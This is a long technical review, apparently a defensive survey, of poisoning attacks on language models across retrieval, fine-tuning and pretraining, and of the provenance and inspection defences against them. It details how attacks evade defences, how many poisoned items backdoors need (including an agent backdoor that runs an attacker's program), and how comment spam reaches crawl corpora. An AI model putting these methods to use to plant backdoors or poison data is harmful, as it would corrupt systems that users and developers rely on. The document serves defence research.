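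Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. In one small model, combining training with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 73% of the original preference for a government source over no source.

Models also differ in how they respond when told how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a sentence saying that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often each model switched to that answer after first answering correctly.

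| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 28% | 26% |

Claude and Gemma mostly disregarded a source described as unreliable, which is what an operator would want from a trust label. Qwen followed the wrong answer about a quarter of the time regardless of the label. GPT-5.4 rarely followed it, but the label made little difference for it too. Switching at 90% isn't necessarily a mistake, because the models answered only about half the questions correctly on their own. The test didn't allow step-by-step reasoning, which might change the results.

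Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar sensitivity in more recent models. Two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all adopted a false claim more often as its source's stated accuracy rose. Wrongly labelling a poisoned page as reliable would therefore make the poison more effective. Opus 5 was much harder to sway than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected correct suggestions. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, it accepted a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

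The operator has to produce the label from a provenance record outside the passage, because an attacker could write "according to the tax authority" at the top of a page. RAGShield's design puts a trust level beside each passage in the prompt, but Patil only simulated that part. The three studies of labels in prompts used false claims chosen by the researchers, and none ran a poisoning attack on a retrieval index with verified labels.

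### Source labels in training data

Developers can also show a model where its training text came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the training program puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90% of pretraining. It leaves the domain out for the last 10% so that the model also works on text without labels.

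Adding metadata to pretraining text is meant to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion, whereas labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores also help if they are fine-grained enough. The benefit may depend on the task, since *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports gains on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones.

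For defence against poisoning, the important question is whether a model learns less from sources that have proved unreliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented names for famous people. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about these names and on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each starting with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.

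The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but without questions that could show which were right. In later tests, the model had absorbed more from the statements with the reliable tag, so the earlier training had, in effect, taught it how much to learn from statements with each tag. The difference was small but grew with model size.

In a more direct test of what the names meant, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data at once. If web domains behaved like the new tag, an attacker could avoid a bad reputation by registering a new domain.

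Models may also be little affected by signs of credibility within the text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents written to implant false facts, and found that changing how credible the people and institutions in those documents seemed had no strong effect on how far the models adopted the facts. This doesn't contradict the other experiment, because a consistent tag before every document is a clearer signal than a professor's name in a paragraph. But the result suggests that a model won't discount a doubtful source on its own.

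None of this work on source labels in training tested a deliberate poisoning attack. The closest experiment used a different kind of label. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on data containing a backdoor, with an instruction before the training examples saying that the model behaves unusually when the prompt contains an unusual token. When the models were later tested without the instruction, the trigger had lost most of its effect. The instruction didn't have to name the specific trigger, but instructions that mentioned no trigger at all worked much less well.

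A plain label such as "from an unverified contractor" would therefore probably not be enough. A developer could use provenance records to decide which examples should carry the stronger warning, though nobody seems to have tried this. The developer would still have to test how the finished model behaves, because *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour can bring it out even after this kind of training.

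## The view that defences should inspect content and behaviour instead

A developer who labels training data by source still has to test the finished model. Some researchers would put most of the effort into tests like these and into inspecting the text itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. What harms a model is what its data says. The words on the tax page affect the answer, and the signature does not.
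2. Origin is at best a proxy for that. Official pages contain mistakes, and anonymous pages are often right.
3. Developers should therefore inspect the data and the trained model, and spend little on records of where the data came from.

GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about the house given to a sister fits this argument, because a test of the chatbot exposed the error and checking where its data came from could not have.

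An inspector can't always see the harm in a text, even if the words cause it. A page that overstates a tax allowance by £1,000 reads as well as a correct one, and only someone who knows the tax rules can tell which is wrong. A backdoor can come from documents that each look harmless, and text written by one model can pass on that model's traits to another without mentioning them.

Inspection relies on proxies too. Most of the methods below measure how natural a passage sounds, how closely it resembles other passages, or how many passages agree with it. Attackers can adapt to all of these, but rewriting a page doesn't change who supplied it. For some facts, such as a deadline that the tax authority sets, origin is more than a proxy because the authority's announcement determines the correct answer.

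Even if origin is only a proxy, defences should inspect content and behaviour instead only if inspection stops more poison for the same money. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for inspection in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They argue that poison can't change a model's behaviour unless the poisoned dataset differs statistically from the clean one, and that a reasonably fast test can always detect the difference. They also note that standard security practice doesn't cover insiders or people who fake their credentials.

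They guarantee only that the test will do better than guessing. On two image datasets, its error rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of the best existing detector's, but the paper reports no experiments on a large language model. The theory also assumes that the data source was clean at some point, and a developer would need to know when, which is a question about provenance.

### Answering from separate passages

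*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of RobustRAG, the defence that combines answers from separate passages. In one, the model can reply "I don't know" to a passage that doesn't help. A program counts how many of the other answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

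For short questions, a keyword is normally kept only if it appears in at least a fifth of the usable answers, with the threshold capped at three answers. With ten usable answers the threshold is two, so one planted passage can't introduce a word of its own. With only five, the threshold drops to one, and a planted word would survive alongside the correct one.

The other version works token by token, combining the predictions the model makes from each passage. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total score, which again limits what an attacker can do with one passage.

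With these limits, the researchers could calculate the worst answer any attacker could cause for each question. With one malicious passage among ten, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer 26% to 38% of short questions correctly, depending on the model, version and dataset. In tests with actual attacks, at most 15% succeeded against RobustRAG, compared with more than 90% in some cases without a defence. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

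The guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are malicious. The method also needs several good passages that each contain the answer. An official index might state a particular tax allowance in only one or two chunks, and then two planted pages could match or outnumber them.

### Clustering the retrieved passages

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove planted passages before they can outweigh the good ones. Attackers often write several similar passages for one question, so the passages' embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages into two groups and discards a group whose embeddings are suspiciously similar. A check on shared wording is meant to save good passages that are grouped with a single planted one.

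The model then generates information about the question from its training and compares this with the surviving passages. It sets aside passages that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from either the generated information or the passages, whichever it rates as more reliable.

With a small Llama model and the highest poisoning rate tested, TrustRAG cut attack success on Natural Questions from 98% to 2%. It took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval. But the model could answer 70% of these questions without retrieval, so much of the protection may have come from what it had learned in training.

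In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned about. They compared it with HotpotQA, an older set based on real facts. Neither test involved an attack.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 3% | 37% |
| Correct with ordinary retrieval | 29% | 49% |
| Correct with TrustRAG | 6% | 44% |
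| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG discarded | 91% | 13% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG discarded nearly everything the model needed. A similar problem could arise with a new tax allowance announced after the model's training ended. The model would have learned last year's figure, and TrustRAG could discard the correct page for contradicting it.

Jung and colleagues also designed an attack to evade content-based defences. It plants ten documents for each question. The table compares its success rate on HotpotQA with that of PoisonedRAG, the older attack. The simplest defence in the table discards any passage that closely repeats the user's question.

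| Defence | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | New attack, GPT-5.4-mini | PoisonedRAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 | New attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard passages that repeat the question | 9% | 76% | 2% | 72% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 61% | 47% | 56% |
| TrustRAG | 6% | 24% | 4% | 8% |

RobustRAG did badly against both attacks because the planted passages outnumbered the good ones. The simplest defence better illustrates the weakness of inspection, because it worked very well until an attacker stopped doing the one thing it detected.

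### Partitioning and masking documents

Two other defences change the search so that fewer poisoned documents reach the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) assumes that an attacker has added text to an irrelevant document to make it rank highly for some question.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It searches with each combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. For example, if a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and RAGPart combines three at a time, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both. If one poisoned fragment is too weak to dominate an average of three, the document won't come up often enough to be kept.

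RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides a few tokens at a time in each. If hiding some tokens makes a document much less similar to the question, those tokens were probably there to raise its rank, so RAGMask deletes them and ranks the documents again.

RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the success of all four attacks tested, on two datasets and with four search models. RAGPart blocked slightly more poison, while RAGMask did less damage to searches for good documents but needed more computation. An attack counted as successful if the search returned a poisoned document, so the results don't measure how often a model would have repeated the poison.

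Neither method can stop a plain false statement. "The capital of France is Berlin" is highly relevant to a question about the capital of France, and it contains no text added to fool the search. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the search stage could stop such a document, because search models measure relevance, not truth.

### Why embeddings miss changed numbers

A later version of the RAGShield paper shows that embeddings can fail to reveal false figures. Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000. The embeddings of the two versions had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

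Patil made 174 changes of this kind and measured them with two embedding models. A filter that flagged any drop in similarity of more than 0.05 would have caught none of them. Large changes to a figure moved the embedding no more than small ones did.

Patil explains this with a short calculation. Many embedding models compute a list of numbers for each token and average the lists. If a passage has *n* tokens and the attacker changes *t* of them, then

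shift in embedding ≤ (*t*/*n*) × *B*

where *B* is the largest change in any one token's list. Changing one token in 200 therefore moves the average by at most 0.5% of *B*. The calculation assumes that the other tokens' lists stay the same, but in modern embedding models each list also depends on the surrounding text. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof.

Patil then ran 100 attacks on a test collection of 12 government-style passages and 1,000 from Natural Questions. RobustRAG, TrustRAG, RAGPart and a simple embedding filter missed between 79% and 90% of the attacks, though Patil again rebuilt these systems instead of running the originals. RobustRAG, which votes on answers and doesn't compare embeddings, failed for a different reason: few passages mentioned the same figure, so there was nothing to outvote the altered one.

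The problem also appeared in real documents, where the embedding filter missed 82% of 430 attacks on text from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

### Checking the claims themselves

Patil's remedy is to compare the figures directly:

1. A program finds dollar amounts and percentages in each document.
2. It links each figure to what the figure describes, using nearby sentences if necessary. The result might be "standard deduction, single filer, $15,000".
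3. It looks up the same item in a registry of figures from other sources. If three sources give $15,000 and the new document gives $15,500, it flags the document.
4. It compares the date of any change with a calendar. US tax figures normally change on 1 January, so a new figure in June would be suspicious.

The system replaces a flagged passage with one from a trusted source that gives the agreed figure. The whole process adds about 8 milliseconds per question and caught all 430 attacks on the IRS text.

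That perfect score is due in large part to the choice of attacks. The registry covered 199 kinds of figure, but Patil attacked only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages, so there was always another copy to compare. A figure that appears only once can't be checked this way. In a separate test with three honest sources, the system detected 83% of the manipulations.

The test for false alarms is even less informative. Patil used 100 passages that contained no government figures, so the program had nothing to check and raised no alarms. An operator would want to know how often it flags an accurate page that gives a new allowance before other pages have been updated.

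An attacker can also write figures in a form that the program doesn't recognise, such as words instead of digits. When Patil tried seven ways to disguise the figures, 31% of the attempts succeeded. A current model can probably read "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars" without difficulty, although Patil expects models to have trouble using figures in these forms. The method also fails if most of the sources for a figure are wrong, and it can't check a false statement that contains no figure.

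Claim checking still needs provenance, because the registry has to record which source gave each figure. Otherwise, ten copies from one publisher could be counted as ten independent confirmations. Patil also keeps signature checking as a first layer against outsiders.

### Filtering training text

The filters that developers already run on pretraining text may remove some poison. Perplexity filters, for example, discard text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

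These filters work best on poisoned text that looks unnatural. When Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity in their retrieval tests, clean documents from Natural Questions averaged 143, and documents containing strings of optimised tokens scored as high as 12,021. But documents poisoned with ordinary English scored 119 or 74, so a filter would have rated them as more natural than the average clean document.

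A filter can also look for the unwanted behaviour itself, such as a particular false claim. But *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training text. The method was meant as a defence, so that the owner of a dataset could plant such a response and later check whether somebody else's model had trained on the data.

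The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Each secret was a random 256-token prompt and a random response of up to ten tokens. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training text. The training text never contained the complete prompt and response, although a poison sample printed in the paper contains fragments of the secret.

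The largest model learned the secrets so well that an unpoisoned model would have had less than a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of matching its results. This measure counts a token as learned if it is among the model's 20 most likely predictions, even if the model would write something else. A developer who searched the training data for the full secret response, as OLMoTrace searches for the words of an answer, would not have found it.

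But a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned sample as low quality. The samples were mostly jumbled words, and the researchers had made no attempt to disguise them. *Winter Soldier* is therefore evidence against searching for a known bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that this kind of poison could get past an ordinary quality filter.

### Clean training and backdoor detection

A developer who suspects that poison got through can keep training the model on clean data to try to overwrite it. This had no measurable effect in *Winter Soldier*. The researchers fine-tuned models pretrained on poisoned data on a further billion clean tokens. The share of secret tokens among the models' top 20 predictions stayed at 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. The clean text was of the same general kind as the pretraining text, so the test doesn't rule out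 that different training, such as safety training, would work better. But NIST cites attacks in which backdoors survived safety training.

The developer can also examine the finished model for a backdoor. Some methods search for an input that makes the output change abruptly, and others look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. These methods do not depend on how the poison got in, so they could also find a backdoor planted by an insider or by a supplier with valid signatures.

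Ordinary tests did not reveal the secret responses that poisoning had trained into the models in *Winter Soldier*. Bouaziz and colleagues found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on seven standard benchmarks. In a small set of examples, the poisoned model continued normal prompts sensibly, and neither random characters nor random tokens triggered the secret response. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because the vocabulary they used allows about 10^1,201 sequences of 256 tokens. A guided search might succeed, but they didn't test one.

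### Where the approaches help each other and where they compete

Provenance can make voting safer. RobustRAG needs good passages to outnumber planted ones, and Xiang and colleagues suggest adding defences that reduce the number of corrupted passages before the vote. Refusing or revoking bad sources would do this. An operator could also group passages by source and give each group one vote, so that a stranger with ten pages on one website would get one vote instead of ten, although an attacker with ten domains would still get ten.

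Inspection in turn helps provenance by supplying the suspect passage that RAGtrap needs. A claim check could flag a false allowance before any user complained, and also catch an honest mistake by the tax authority.

Provenance checks compete with content and behaviour inspection for computing and staff time. An operator can check a document's hash and signature once, on arrival, whereas RobustRAG and TrustRAG add computation to every query. Both approaches also block some legitimate pages, which someone has to review.

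For a small official index with known publishers, the evidence favours funding checks at entry first, and then claim checks on the figures that could do the most harm. A developer working with billions of web pages will have to rely mainly on inspection, because few of the pages come with a publisher's signature to check and quality classifiers are already part of the pipeline.

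## How little poison suffices at each stage, and what partial coverage then achieves

If only some publishers sign their pages, an attacker can still poison the unsigned ones. How much partial signing helps therefore depends on how much poison an attack needs. Researchers have measured this at all three stages, and in most of their experiments the number of poisoned items mattered far more than their share of the data.

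### A few passages in a retrieval index

Kapelinski and Kreutz, among others, tested their defences against an attack from *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants five passages that contain the question and support the answer. The attack succeeded 90% of the time in databases of millions of texts.

The size of the database matters little because the planted passages compete only with others that rank highly for the same question. If the system gives the model five passages, five well-written fakes can take every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when more of the retrieved passages are poisoned than contain the correct answer. The attacker also needs new passages for each question, so planting false answers to 100 unrelated questions would take about 500 passages.

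Tests of such attacks often leave out chunking and reranking, two steps that working systems use. In reranking, a second model reads the question together with each retrieved passage and keeps the passages that answer it best. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG and two later attacks with and without these steps, then designed an attack to survive them. The table gives the range of success rates across six models and three sets of questions.

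| Attack | Search only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| The researchers' own attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The older attacks fail largely because chunking breaks up the planted document. Nie and colleagues measured this by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. They found that a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.70 to get through reranking reliably. PoisonedRAG's median ratio was 0.32 with 128-character chunks and about 0.71 with 512-character chunks, so longer chunks give much less protection. A system like GOV.UK Chat, which splits pages at their headings, might keep a short planted page in one piece.

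The new attack makes each part of the document answer the question on its own, and adjusts the wording until similar search and reranking models score it highly. It kept a median ratio of 0.81 even at 128 characters. The researchers say a single passage can be enough if it ranks first. An operator can therefore expect chunking and reranking to stop an attacker who copies an old method, but not one who prepares for these steps.

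### Dozens to thousands of fine-tuning examples

The team behind Anthropic's gibberish backdoor also poisoned fine-tuning sets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied after a trigger phrase. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and this had little effect on the attack. An equation fitted to their results shows how little:

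attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. According to the equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, using a trigger that made the model answer in German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, mattered more than the size of the set. The number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tested.

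Other behaviours take more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that can operate other software, use a tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, a backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean examples helped the attacker rather than protecting the model, because they taught it to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

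Clean data can even make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

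Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training tends to link German with the task. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the influence of German, so the name is the better predictor.

A developer who tests each contractor's examples by training a model on them alone could therefore approve a batch that creates a backdoor when combined with everyone else's. The attack still needs a minimum amount of poison. In another experiment, the researchers used outdated bird names to make a model write like someone from the nineteenth century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model did so in 77% of its answers to Michael, compared with 8% when a set of the same size contained 100 poisoned examples.

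### 250 pretraining documents for a simple backdoor

For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all the largest ones, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest, all smaller models, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100.

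The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked about equally well on both, so a developer can't count on a larger corpus to dilute this kind of poison.

But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not put these models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They tried a simplified version on models with the German backdoor. About 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 almost removed it from a smaller model. However, these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly by showing the model answering German questions in English, and a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted would find it harder to write them.

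Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor, which makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean examples, human preferences and computer tasks.

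They used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows results for their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, which gives the estimate of 500,000 documents in the first two rows.

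| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare characters | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare characters | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor can thus survive a full course of clean post-training, but 250 documents were far too few. The comparison with the gibberish experiment is slightly unfair because the gibberish documents were about eight times as long. The row with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a better match, and the attack barely worked at that size.

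The researchers did not test the file-path trigger on this model between 250 and 500,000 documents, so the number that a reliable attack needs could be anywhere in that range. They also did not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. With the rare characters, 50,000 documents gave 21% success in a smaller model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the larger one. These were single runs, and success in three runs with about 500,000 documents ranged from 4% to 20%.

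Evidence on model size conflicts too. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, Hu and colleagues measured success rates of 13%, 52% and 93% as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, also at 0.1% of tokens. The poison raised the preference for that company by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models, but after clean fine-tuning less of the effect remained in the largest (3 points, at 1.3 billion parameters) than in the smallest (7 points). Neither study trained a model anywhere near the size of the leading commercial ones.

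### A formula for partial coverage

Coverage is the share of a body of data whose origin someone can check. Patil offers a formula for what it achieves in RAGShield, the retrieval system that checks signatures when documents arrive. If a share *p* of the documents have valid signatures and the attacker can't forge one, then

attack success rate ≤ (1 − *p*) × success rate without the defence

Suppose an attack normally succeeds 90% of the time. With 90% of the documents signed, the formula puts the limit at 9%.

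Patil begins the proof by stating that the system rejects every new document without a valid signature. If so, an outsider's new pages never enter the index, and the attack fails whether 10% or 90% of the older documents are signed. Patil then allows the attacker to put poison into the unsigned share. This is possible only if the system still admits some unsigned documents, or if the attacker poisoned the older ones before the checks began.

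In either case, the formula holds only if the attack's success falls in proportion to the unsigned share, an assumption Patil doesn't state. This could be true if the attacker had to target a question at random and the system answered 90% of questions from signed pages alone. But attackers choose their questions, and ordinary search ranks passages by similarity without regard to signatures.

An operator might have an index of 100,000 pages, of which 90,000 are signed, and still admit unsigned pages. If an attacker adds five pages about the tax allowance, the search returns the same passages as it would if nobody had signed anything. The attack therefore still succeeds 90% of the time, ten times the formula's supposed limit of 9%. If publishers signed another 9,000 of the older pages, that limit would fall to 0.9%, but the attack would work as well as before.

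Ranking signed pages higher could change the result, but Patil says the formula doesn't depend on ranking. None of the paper's experiments tests the formula by varying the share of signed documents. This matters in practice because the design includes a fallback for organisations that can't yet require signatures. At its lowest level, the system checks only a page's web address over an encrypted connection. An attacker with a website could pass that check unless the operator also restricted which addresses to accept.

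### The same problem in a pretraining corpus

Suppose publishers have signed 90% of a 260-billion-token corpus, the size used to train the largest model in the gibberish experiment, and the developer still uses the 26 billion unsigned tokens. The unsigned part is about 62,000 times as large as the 420,000 poisoned tokens the attack needs. Even with 99.9% signed, it would be more than 600 times as large. Coverage would have to exceed 99.9998% for the unsigned part to be too small to hold the poison.

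A different rule gives a very different result with the same coverage. Suppose the developer keeps all the signed pages but only 1% of the unsigned ones, chosen at random. The attacker's pages then have a 1% chance each of getting in. The general calculation is

items to plant = items needed ÷ admission rate

where the admission rate is the share of the attacker's items that end up in the data. To get 250 pages in, the attacker must now plant about 25,000. Because the selection is random, being 95% sure of success would take about 28,000.

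How much text the developer loses under this rule depends on coverage. Discarding 99% of unsigned text removes 9.9% of the corpus if publishers have signed 90% of it, but 89% if they have signed only 10%. Wider signing therefore helps against this attack by letting the developer apply a strict rule without losing much text, and does little if the developer keeps admitting unsigned pages as before.

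The rule also has to limit how much text one source can supply. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page bigger. A long page might be less effective than many short ones, since Souly and colleagues found that poison concentrated in fewer training steps took more examples to work. A developer who recorded each page's source could limit the number of pages and the amount of text from each website. With a limit of one short page per site, the attacker would need about 25,000 websites.

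### Measuring the admission rate

Graf and colleagues estimated the admission rate for one easy way in, which is to post comments on other people's web pages. They avoided posting anything on real sites. They put their text in place of existing comments in archived copies of pages, then ran the copies through the extraction program and filters used for an open pretraining corpus. Three conditions had to hold:

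- **The page has comments.** The researchers found them on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl.
- **The comment survives text extraction.** This happened 71.9% of the time.
- **The page passes the filters.** Only 5.5% of pages passed all of them, which included rules on length and repetition, a language check and a quality classifier.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the corpus. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider possible with automated posting.

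That figure includes pages without comments, which an attacker can skip. On pages where the attacker can post, the admission rate is about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 comments. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would create a backdoor. Moderators and spam filters would also stop some comments, which the simulation couldn't measure.

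The share of poison that reaches the training data depends heavily on the route. Advertisements place a stranger's text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load, so the researchers concluded that poison in advertisements would not reach the training data.

They suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Both measures lower the admission rate without requiring any publisher to sign. However, they require recording more than a web address, since a comment has the same address as the article above it.

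### How admission differs by stage

The table applies a 1% admission rate to some of the attacks above. The last row uses the only amount of poison at which that attack worked reliably, so the real minimum may be much lower.

| Attack | Items that must get in | Items to plant at 1% admission |
|---|---|---|
| False answer to one question, retrieval | 1 to 5 | 100 to 500 |
| German answers, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 5,000 to 9,000 |
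| Gibberish, pretraining | 250 | 25,000 |
| Running the attacker's program, pretraining | Up to 500,000 | Up to 50 million |

Admitting only 1% of outsiders' pages is a weak defence for a retrieval index, because an attacker can easily plant a few hundred pages and get a few of them admitted. The operator needs to admit almost no pages from outsiders, at least on subjects such as tax, where a wrong answer does real harm. This is feasible for an index with a short list of known publishers. An index that takes in new pages from the open web may admit nearly everything the attacker writes, and the attack's success then depends on how those pages rank.

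In fine-tuning, the attacker's main obstacle is becoming a supplier. Once a developer has hired a contractor, most of that contractor's examples probably go into the set, whether or not they are signed. If ten contractors each supply 1,000 of a set's 10,000 examples, one contractor's share is enough for every fine-tuning backdoor in Souly's experiments and about enough for the one in *SilentCall*. Limiting each contractor to 40 examples would require 250 contractors, and several could still collude.

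Spot checks are more practical. If reviewers read a random 10% of the examples and always recognise poison, they have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of 50 poisoned examples. The provenance record would then let the developer remove everything else from the same contractor. If the reviewers recognise only one in ten of the poisoned examples they read, the chance falls to about 40%. They would have almost no chance of recognising poison like the lists of numbers in *Homeopathic Learning*.

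In pretraining, a developer who uses the open web can't exclude every poisoned page, but admitting a smaller share of them multiplies the number an attacker must post. If the developer admitted 1% of poisoned pages, an attacker would need to post about 25,000 to get 250 into the corpus. A simple backdoor would still be possible, since Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach far more pages than that. But website moderators and the developer's filters would have many more chances to notice the campaign than if the attacker posted only 250 pages.

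## How much data has an origin that can be checked

Those calculations used hypothetical shares of signed text. How much data really has a checkable origin depends on what counts as a check. The weakest check uses a record of the address or supplier that the data came from. A stronger one adds a recorded hash, which exposes later changes. The strongest uses the publisher's signature on the content, so nobody has to trust the collector's records.

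Only the table's figure for news photographs comes from a measurement. The other entries are rough judgements based on how people usually store each kind of data.

| Data | Address or supplier recorded? | Hash recorded? | Signed by the publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News photographs online | Yes | Seldom | Under 1% signed by anyone |
| Raw web crawl | Yes | Yes, by the crawler | Almost never |
| Processed pretraining corpus | Often, but perhaps one address of several | Sometimes | Almost never |
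| Public fine-tuning datasets | For the dataset, less often for each example | For whole files | Rarely |
| Company documents | Usually the account that uploaded them | Sometimes | Rarely, except for email |
| Pages from open web search | Yes | Seldom | Almost never |

### Signed images

C2PA's standard covered images years before it covered text, so images show how far signing spreads once the tools exist. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the standard, and Adobe has built it into Creative Cloud, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) signs still images but not video. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a campaign group, says in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026) that Google's Pixel 10 phone brought the technology to millions of people.

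Apple has chosen a different system. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor, then has Apple's cloud servers develop the picture and give it an Apple signature. Gregory (2026), who has argued for more than a decade that cameras should have such a feature, welcomes it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. A developer would presumably need separate procedures to verify Apple's pictures and C2PA's.

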